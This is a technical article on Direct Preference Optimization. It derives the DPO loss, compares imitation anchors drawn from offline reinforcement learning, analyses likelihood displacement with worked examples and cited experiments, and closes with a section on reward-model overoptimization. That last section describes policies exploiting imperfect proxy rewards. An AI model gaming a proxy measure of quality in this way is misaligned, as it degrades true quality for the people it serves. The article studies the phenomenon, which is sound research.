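# The imitation anchor in preference optimization, seen through offline reinforcement learning

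## Preference optimization as a problem of learning from fixed data

Preference optimization methods train language models on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a prompt with two responses and a label marking the one preferred by a judge, who may be a person or another model. Developers usually apply these methods after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce good example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, DPO.

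DPO learns from a fixed dataset, with no new responses written or judged during training, which makes the method simple and reduces the computation it needs. Offline reinforcement learning has the same restriction, since it studies how to choose good actions using only a record of past ones. Researchers in that field ran into extrapolation error, meaning bad estimates of the value of actions missing from the record, and they usually dealt with it by keeping the learner close to the record. DPO has comparable problems, as the probability of the preferred answers can fall during training and the model can get worse as training goes on.

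Preference optimization could borrow the imitation anchor from offline reinforcement learning. An imitation anchor is any part of a training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from the data, or from a model that imitates the data. DPO already has one in theory, but people disagree about whether it works, whether it needs strengthening, and whether better data would make it unnecessary. The disagreement depends on mathematics that is short enough to go through in full.

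### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy $\pi$ that assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In the textbook procedure, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the SFT model and ask a labeller to pick the better one. Each comparison yields a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ containing the prompt, the winning response and the losing response.

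In practice, the model that wrote the data may be unrelated to the model being trained. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations that each end in two responses from an unknown large language model.

To turn choices into something a model can fit, nearly all of this literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

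$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only an infinite gap would make the preference certain. If a pair appears in the data only once, the best-fitting gap for that pair alone is infinite, because one observation is consistent with a preference of any strength.

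The model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model also excludes circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

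### The reward objective and its solution

Before DPO, the standard procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model. The second stage maximizes

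$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of parting. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

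KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The divergence used here puts the trained policy first, which makes it the reverse KL, an average over the policy's own responses. The forward KL puts the reference first and averages over the reference's responses. Song and colleagues conclude that estimating the reverse KL requires fresh samples from the policy in training, while the forward KL needs only samples that can be collected beforehand.

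The objective has an exact solution, and four steps lead to it.

1. Divide by $-\beta$. Maximizing the objective now means minimizing the average, under $\pi$, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$.
2. Write $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$ and move it into the denominator. The quantity to minimize becomes the average of $\log\big(\pi / [\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)]\big)$.
3. That denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it. What remains is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

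$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

4. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is $\pi^*$.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference gives response A a probability of 0.9 and response B 0.1, and B's reward is one unit higher. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.23. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives B more than 0.999. If the reference gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward.

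### Deriving the DPO loss

The formula for $\pi^*$ is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

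Now put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the gap between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The sum that nobody could compute is gone. What remains is a prediction of human preferences that involves only the optimal policy and the reference. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss. Write $s_\theta(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the score that a response to the prompt now receives. The loss on one recorded pair is

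$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big),$$

and training minimizes the average of this over the dataset. The score $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The policy doubles as a reward model, and no separate one exists. Nothing is lost in generality by this: any reward function has an equivalent of this form, differing from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, every implicit reward is zero, and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each gradient step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a larger weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that $\beta$ changes only the size of this push for a given pair, not its direction. Because the loss depends on the difference between two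 log-ratios, it can decrease while both probabilities fall, as long as the loser's falls faster. This fall in the winner's probability is called likelihood displacement.

Song and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the implicit reward matches the true reward for every prompt and every response, although people often cite the derivation as proof that the two are the same. At best, supervised learning guarantees a small average error on responses like those in the training data. Most of the consequences of DPO's fixed dataset come from this gap between being accurate on every response and being accurate on average over the training distribution.

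### The same problem as offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy normally acts, observes a reward, and adjusts. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline version as learning from a fixed dataset that some behaviour policy, possibly unknown, collected once. The new policy does not interact with the environment until training ends. DPO fits this description closely.

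| Offline reinforcement learning | Preference optimization |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt |
| Action | Whole response |
| Policy | Language model |
| Behaviour policy | Whatever wrote the responses in the dataset |
| Recorded rewards | Recorded choices between two responses |
| Behaviour cloning (imitating the recorded actions) | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Trying a new action | Sampling a new response and having someone judge it |

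Treating the whole response as a single action makes preference optimization a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one step. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. The single-action view is enough for most arguments about anchors, but it leaves out the way errors in estimated value can build up over many steps in ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

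The row for the behaviour policy needs care because the theory usually assumes that the reference policy generated the data. When it didn't, staying close to the reference is not the same as staying close to the data. To reduce this mismatch when they lacked the model that had generated a dataset, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used that as the reference.

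### A penalty that nobody measures

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. In RLHF, the training program samples responses from the current policy and computes the penalty on them, so the penalty rises if the policy starts producing strange text. DPO computes its loss only on the two responses in each recorded pair. Its derivation guarantees a KL-penalized policy if the fit is perfect everywhere, but if the fit is good only on the recorded data, the loss does not measure what the policy does elsewhere.

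Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case that has no prompt and only three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset holds one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is then $\log\big(1 + (\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$, which is zero for any policy with $\pi(b) = 0$ and $\pi(a) > 0$. It is therefore zero whether the probability taken from b goes to a or to c, the worst response.

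Real response spaces are far larger than any dataset, so the same freedom is much greater in practice. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, show that when some recorded preferences conflict, the loss can have infinitely many minimizers that put weight on responses outside the data. Training a neural network cannot reach every one of these minimizers, because the network's parameters tie the probabilities of similar responses together. This can help, as in a case constructed by Song and colleagues where such ties lead DPO to raise the probability of the best response even though the dataset does not contain it. The improvement comes from how the network generalizes, not from the KL penalty.

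### Three kinds of anchor

Of the three anchors that recur in the debate, the KL penalty inside DPO is the weakest in practice. It is a reverse KL in the derivation, but training never evaluates it on the policy's own samples.

A second option is to add an SFT loss on the chosen responses, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the DPO loss. This is ordinary imitation, and it acts on absolute probabilities, whereas DPO acts only on relative ones. Up to a constant, the SFT loss is the forward KL from the distribution of chosen responses to the policy, so an offline method can compute it without new samples. Liu and colleagues call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization, and others call it "DPO+SFT".

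The remaining option replaces the KL divergence with one that grows faster. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

If the policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely than the reference does, that response contributes $\log 1000$, about 7, to the average in the reverse KL. The corresponding average for chi-squared uses the ratio itself, so the same response contributes 1,000.

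Liu and colleagues' toy case shows how the measures differ. The first row is the reference policy, and the other three are policies that minimize the DPO loss.

| Probabilities of a, b, c | DPO loss | Reverse KL from reference | SFT loss on a | Chi-squared from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
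| 0.01, 0, 0.99 | 0 | 2.23 | 4.61 | 4.40 |

The DPO loss alone cannot distinguish the sensible policy in the second row from the absurd one in the fourth, but any of the quantities in the last three columns would if training computed it.

### Coverage and pessimism

Whether an anchor is strong enough depends on how much the data can tell the learner about the responses it might move towards. Coverage is the name for this: how well the dataset represents the responses that a given policy would produce. Huang and colleagues measure it with the coefficient

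$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

again averaged over prompts, and on the assumption that the reference policy wrote the data. The reference itself has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible. A policy that always gives one particular response, which the reference gives one time in a thousand, has a coefficient of 1,000. For long responses the ratios get out of hand quickly. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens twice as likely as the reference does, the ratio for the whole response is $2^{100}$, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros.

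If a learned reward has a root-mean-square error of $e$ on the reference's responses, the coefficient limits its average absolute error on the responses of $\pi$ to at most $\sqrt{C^\pi}\,e$. For a policy with a coefficient of 100, an error of 0.1 on the reference's responses could become an error of 1 on the policy's own. The coefficient is also related to the chi-squared divergence by $C^\pi = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and this identity is Huang and colleagues' main reason for choosing that divergence as an anchor.

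Theorists classify algorithms by which policies the data must cover. Under a single-policy concentrability guarantee, the amount of data an algorithm needs to match a good policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. Under all-policy concentrability, it depends on the coverage of the worst-covered policy the learner could choose. If a dataset has many short answers and hardly any long ones, an algorithm with the first kind of guarantee will do about as well as the best policy that gives short answers. With only the second kind, the thin data on long answers may lead the learner to overrate one of them and settle on it.

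Algorithms usually get the better guarantee by being pessimistic. A pessimistic learner judges each policy by a low estimate of its value that is still consistent with the data. Suppose one response has an estimated value of 0.7, with a margin of error of 0.05, and another has an estimated value of 0.8, with a margin of 0.4. A learner that goes by the estimates alone picks the second, while a pessimistic learner compares the lower bounds, 0.65 and 0.4, and picks the first. A pessimistic learner will sometimes reject a response that is actually better, but Huang and colleagues note that single-policy concentrability ensures it never does much worse than the reference policy, whose own data cover it perfectly.

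Nobody knows how to compute such low estimates exactly for a large language model, so an anchor uses distance from the reference, or from the data, as a proxy for uncertainty. This proxy can overstate uncertainty when a response is far from the reference but easy to judge from similar examples. It can also understate uncertainty when a policy is close to the reference in KL but puts noticeable weight on a response that the data barely cover.

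## How the probability of preferred answers falls

Likelihood displacement is possible because the DPO loss falls whenever the winner's log-probability rises relative to the loser's, even if both drop. If the winner's probability drops from 0.2 to 0.1 while the loser's drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the winner goes from twice as likely as the loser to ten times as likely, and the loss falls. The probability removed from both must go to other responses.

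In practice, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer often fall. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive both towards zero, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes the problem as critical. Following a single gradient step helps explain why it is so common.

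### A gradient step on a one-token answer

Suppose every response is a single token. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and each token $v$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $W_v$ of the same length. The inner product $W_v\cdot h$ is the token's logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, so

$$\log\pi(v\mid x) = W_v\cdot h - \log\sum_u e^{W_u\cdot h}.$$

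The second term is the same for every token and cancels from the gap between winner and loser:

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x) = (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})\cdot h.$$

The gap grows fastest when $h$ moves along the difference of the two output vectors, $d = W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, and a gradient step moves it in exactly that direction. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ changes the log-probability of any token $v$ by

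$$\varepsilon\Big[W_v\cdot d - \sum_u \pi(u\mid x)\,W_u\cdot d\Big].$$

The first term measures how well the token's output vector aligns with $d$. The second is the average alignment over the vocabulary, weighted by current probability. A token gains probability if it aligns with $d$ better than average, and the same rule applies to the winner. When the winner and loser have similar output vectors, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction, and what remains may point towards a different token's output vector.

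In this example, three tokens have fixed output vectors: No $(-1,2)$, Never $(-2,2)$ and Yes $(2,0)$. An annotator prefers No to Never. No's vector minus Never's is $(1,0)$, so training increases the first coordinate of the hidden state and leaves the second unchanged. The second coordinate distinguishes No and Never from Yes, but it cancels in the subtraction because No and Never have the same value there. The table tracks the hidden state starting at $(0,1)$, with $\beta = 1$ and the starting model as the reference.

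| Hidden state | No-over-Never gap | DPO loss | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| (0.2, 1) | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

The loss improves in every row. The probability of No rises slightly at first, because Never starts with almost half of the probability and loses it faster. After that, probability shifts to Yes, the only token whose logit is rising. By $(1,1)$ the preferred answer has about half its original probability, and the model answers Yes two times out of three.

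The same three tokens can also produce a harmless fall. If the annotator prefers No to Yes, the difference is $(-3,2)$. A step of one tenth of this difference moves the hidden state from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.3,1.2)$. The probability of No falls from 0.47 to 0.42, while that of Never rises from 0.47 to 0.57. The preferred answer has again lost probability, but this time to a near-synonym.

In real training the output vectors move too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the result that allows for this, in which two quantities lower the winner's probability. One is the inner product between the winner's and the loser's output vectors. The other is how closely the remaining tokens' output vectors align with the difference between those two, weighted by each token's probability. Since the directions of output vectors tend to encode meaning, this could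 explain why probability sometimes moves to a token with the opposite meaning.

### Experiments on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues tested the one-token case on three models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one pass through the data, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of tokens and averaged the largest drop in the preferred token's probability from each run.

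| Model | Preference | Winner's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of Yes |
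| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

The "other forms" differ only in capitalization or a leading space, which makes them separate tokens. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the winner, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The drops in the table range from 0.21 to 0.96, but their size doesn't reliably indicate how harmful they are. The largest, in Llama-3-8B, mostly moved probability from one form of "Yes" to another, while Gemma-2B's smallest drop moved some probability to the opposite answer. The catastrophic cases in the table are those where the winner and loser meant nearly the same thing, as in the worked example.

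The results were similar when they skipped the initial fine-tuning, and when they replaced DPO with IPO, a variant that uses a squared loss.

### Longer answers and the CHES score

A longer response has a hidden state at every position, and the update depends on these hidden states as well as on the output vectors. A gradient step changes the output vectors in proportion to the hidden states at which the tokens occurred. If the preferred and rejected responses produce similar hidden states, changes meant to lower the probability of the rejected response also affect the probability of the preferred one.

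Razin and colleagues turned this into a score that anyone with access to the model can compute before training. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden states the model produces while reading the winner, one for each token it has to predict, and let $S_l$ be the same sum for the loser. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = S_w\cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2.$$

If $S_w = (2,1)$ and $S_l = (3,1)$, the score is $7 - 5 = 2$. With $S_l = (-1,2)$, it is $0 - 5 = -5$. A higher score predicts that training on the pair will lower the winner's probability more. The exact expression in their theorem multiplies each inner product of hidden states by its own coefficient between −2 and 2. They found that most coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked, so the score sets them all to one. The theorem also treats hidden states as free parameters, although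 in a real network they depend on shared weights.

Because the score relies on these simplifications, the researchers tested it empirically. They ranked all pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by CHES, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the outcome perfectly. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with low scores.

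CHES has a length bias. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalized version when they filtered data. The score also predicts only how far the probability of the preferred response falls, not which responses gain that probability. This can matter a great deal. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

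### Capacity, edit distance and the 3D-properties

According to Razin and colleagues, earlier work by Tajwar and colleagues (2024) attributed displacement partly to limited model capacity, because a model that is too small cannot raise every winner's probability while lowering every loser's. The single-prompt experiments show that limited capacity is not necessary for displacement, since a model with eight billion parameters has ample capacity to prefer one token to another after one prompt. More data can still make displacement worse, as Tajwar and colleagues observed, and Razin and colleagues show that extra examples can lower a winner's probability even when they express unrelated preferences.

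Pal and colleagues (2024) pointed to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that a few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one response into the other. When Razin and colleagues repeated their ranking test with edit distance in place of CHES, the test did not identify the harmful pairs, and the winners' log-probability rose in almost every group. Identical responses show why textual similarity is the wrong measure. Their edit distance is zero, but the two halves of the DPO gradient cancel, so the pair has no effect. Its CHES score is also zero. No and Never share few letters, yet training on that pair sharply lowers the winner's probability.

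Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, locate the cause in an imbalance between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find

$$\frac{\partial\ell/\partial\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\partial\ell/\partial\pi(y_w\mid x)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If the winner has a probability of 0.4 and the loser 0.001, the loser's gradient is 400 times as large as the winner's. According to one analysis, training goes through three successive stages, called the three Ds: a drastic drop in the loser's probability, degradation into merely suppressing the loser, and dispersion of probability over unseen responses.

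The imbalance depends on the choice of variable. The loss is written in terms of log-probabilities, and its gradients with respect to them are always equal and opposite. The derivative with respect to the loser's probability becomes very large only because that probability is tiny, so a given change in log-probability corresponds to a minute change in probability. The ratio alone therefore cannot explain why the winner's probability falls. Yan and colleagues attribute the last stage to the tokens and patterns that winner and loser often share, which is again the overlap that Razin and colleagues analyse.

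Their account does draw attention to how long training keeps pushing down the rejected answer's probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair whose ratio of preferred to rejected probability has grown a thousandfold still has two thirds of its initial weight in the gradient. Training can therefore keep widening the gap long after the model ranks the pair correctly.

Yan and colleagues demonstrated the full sequence using a small network, four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The winners' probability rose early in training and later fell, while the unseen responses gained probability. The effect was mildest when winners and losers both started out likely, at 0.12 each, as they would if the data were on-policy (sampled from the model being trained). In that case, the optimal answer's probability peaked at about 0.6.

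They then varied the source of the data for two language models on mathematics problems, with GPT-4 as the grader. For Baichuan2-13B, the share of answers with full marks rose from 32.2% before DPO to 37.1% with on-policy pairs, but fell to 26.8% when both responses came from other sources. For the larger Baichuan2-33B, it rose from 44.5% to 47.5% with on-policy pairs and to 46.6% when both responses came from other sources. On-policy data gave the best results for both models, but outside data clearly hurt only the smaller one.

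*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes work on a "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of nearly every response and concentrates it on the one that was already most likely under the model. The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, may explain this. A step that lowers one token's log-probability raises the logit of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains most. When responses are one token long, the preferred response's half of the gradient cancels this effect exactly. In longer responses, the cancellation is no longer exact once the two texts diverge, because the model is then predicting from different contexts.

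### Overlapping gradients

Several of these explanations fit into one equation. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that for a wide range of preference losses, training on one pair in very small steps changes the log-probabilities at the rates

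$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) = a_w\|g_w\|^2 - a_l\,g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) = a_w\,g_w\cdot g_l - a_l\|g_l\|^2.$$

The loss determines only the weights $a_w$ and $a_l$. In DPO the two are equal, so the winner's probability falls whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Training on a pair with DPO can therefore lower the probability of its winner only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer. CHES has the same form as this condition but uses summed hidden states in place of full gradients.

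The equation explains why the probability of No rises and then falls in the No-and-Never example. At $(0,1)$, the inner product of the two tokens' gradients with respect to the hidden state is −0.18, so the probability of No rises. At $(1,1)$, the inner product is 7.3, which exceeds No's squared gradient length of 5.4, so the probability falls.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair of answers. The preferred answer's probability rose and the rejected answer's fell. Other responses' probabilities hardly changed, except that one response with a meaning close to the preferred answer's also became more likely. After one step on a whole batch, many preferred answers became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to semantic correlation, in which an update for one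 response also affects responses with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues found that a preferred answer's probability could fall even when training on a single prompt. This can be consistent with the single-pair result because they followed the probability through training, and an answer that becomes more likely on the first step can still become less likely later.

Kim and colleagues also give a theorem under which a response's probability rises after a step if it wins more of its recorded comparisons than the current model predicts. At the start of DPO the model predicts 50% for every pair, so any response that has won all its comparisons should rise. But the formula includes only the response's own gradient and omits its overlap with the gradients of other responses, so the falls in the batch experiment measure how much that omission matters.

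One remedy is to reduce the loser's weight. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the loser's implicit reward by a factor $f$ below 1. They prove that this changes the winners' average log-probability, relative to an ordinary DPO step, by $1-f$ times a weighted average of $g_w\cdot g_l$. For a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback's test set, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the weighted average was also positive, so the factor raises the winners' average log-probability relative to that step. It also narrows the margin between winners and losers, and a smaller $f$ narrows it more.

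The benchmark results suggest that raising the winners' probability helps only up to a point. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers to conversational questions, Llama 3-8B scored 5.64 after fine-tuning and 6.51 after DPO. DPO-Shift scored 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ but only 6.12 with $f = 0.5$, although the smaller factor gave the winners a higher probability. The scores vary irregularly with $f$, with 6.44 at $f = 0.95$, so DPO-Shift's advantage over DPO may be partly noise. Raising $f$ to 1.05 made the model produce unreadable text.

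Chen and colleagues work out how far to rebalance the two gradients. When the gradients overlap, the winner's probability does not fall and the loser's does not rise only if the ratio $a_w/a_l$ lies within a certain band. Below the band both probabilities fall, and above it both rise. If the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.8 and the loser's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the winner's, the band runs from 1.2 to about 1.9. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low for such a pair. DPO-Shift has a ratio of $1/f$, so $f = 0.8$ gives 1.25, which is inside the band, and $f = 0.5$ gives 2, which is above it. As the gradients become parallel, the band shrinks to a point, and no choice of weights can raise the winner's probability while lowering the loser's.

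Their method, reward calibration, estimates the lengths of the gradients during training and adjusts the weights towards the middle of the band. With Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the uncalibrated run had collapsed, scoring near chance on two multiple-choice tests. Several other losses averaged about 36 without calibration. With Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had trained normally, the gain was 0.5 points, so calibration seems to help more when training would otherwise fail.

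### Whether the fall does harm

A recorded winner is usually one of many acceptable ways to answer, so a model can make that exact wording less likely and still answer well. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, go further and argue that winners should be expected to fall under the usual procedure. Their argument starts from an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

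The left side is the average implicit reward of responses drawn from the reference policy, and it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Suppose the reference gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22, even though the policy may have moved in the right direction.

Developers often create the reference by fine-tuning on the winners. The winners then look roughly like samples from the reference, so their average log-probability must fall if the policy changes. In a Reddit summarization experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the implicit rewards of winners and losers both declined when fine-tuning came first. Without fine-tuning, the implicit reward of the winners stayed above zero.

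The identity holds for any policy that differs from the reference, whether better or worse, so it cannot show that a particular fall is harmless. It also does not explain the fall in Razin and colleagues' experiments, where the reference already gave Yes a probability of 0.99 and the annotator preferred Yes. The identity did not require the policy to move away from that answer, and displacement also occurred in models that had not been fine-tuned beforehand. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that the usual procedure lowers the probability of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", and that this could cause overfitting.

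Measured quality provides better evidence for tolerating some displacement. In their study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues compared how far the winners' log-probability had fallen on held-out data with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's own. As the log-probability fell, the model's win rate first rose, then dropped once the fall passed a threshold. Improvement came with some displacement, but the comparison cannot show whether the same improvement was possible with less.

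## Why more preference training can make a model worse

Over-optimization occurs when further optimizing a policy for an imperfect measure of quality lowers its true quality. For example, Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate rose and then dropped. Researchers had already found the same pattern in RLHF, where the imperfect measure is a separate reward model.

### Training against a separate reward model

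In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized a policy against a proxy, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

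The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy to the optimized one. The gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted separately for each method (the original calls the second one β, which already stands for the KL coefficient here). With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a KL of about 20 and is back at its starting level by about 148. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test. The researchers chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

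Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the decline. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores partly selects for lucky noise, so the gold score rises less than the proxy predicts but never falls. For it to fall, the proxy has to make new kinds of errors on responses unlike its training data. For example, a proxy might learn to score longer answers higher and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of $\gamma$ to such failures, and $\gamma$ shrank as the proxies got larger.

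They ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

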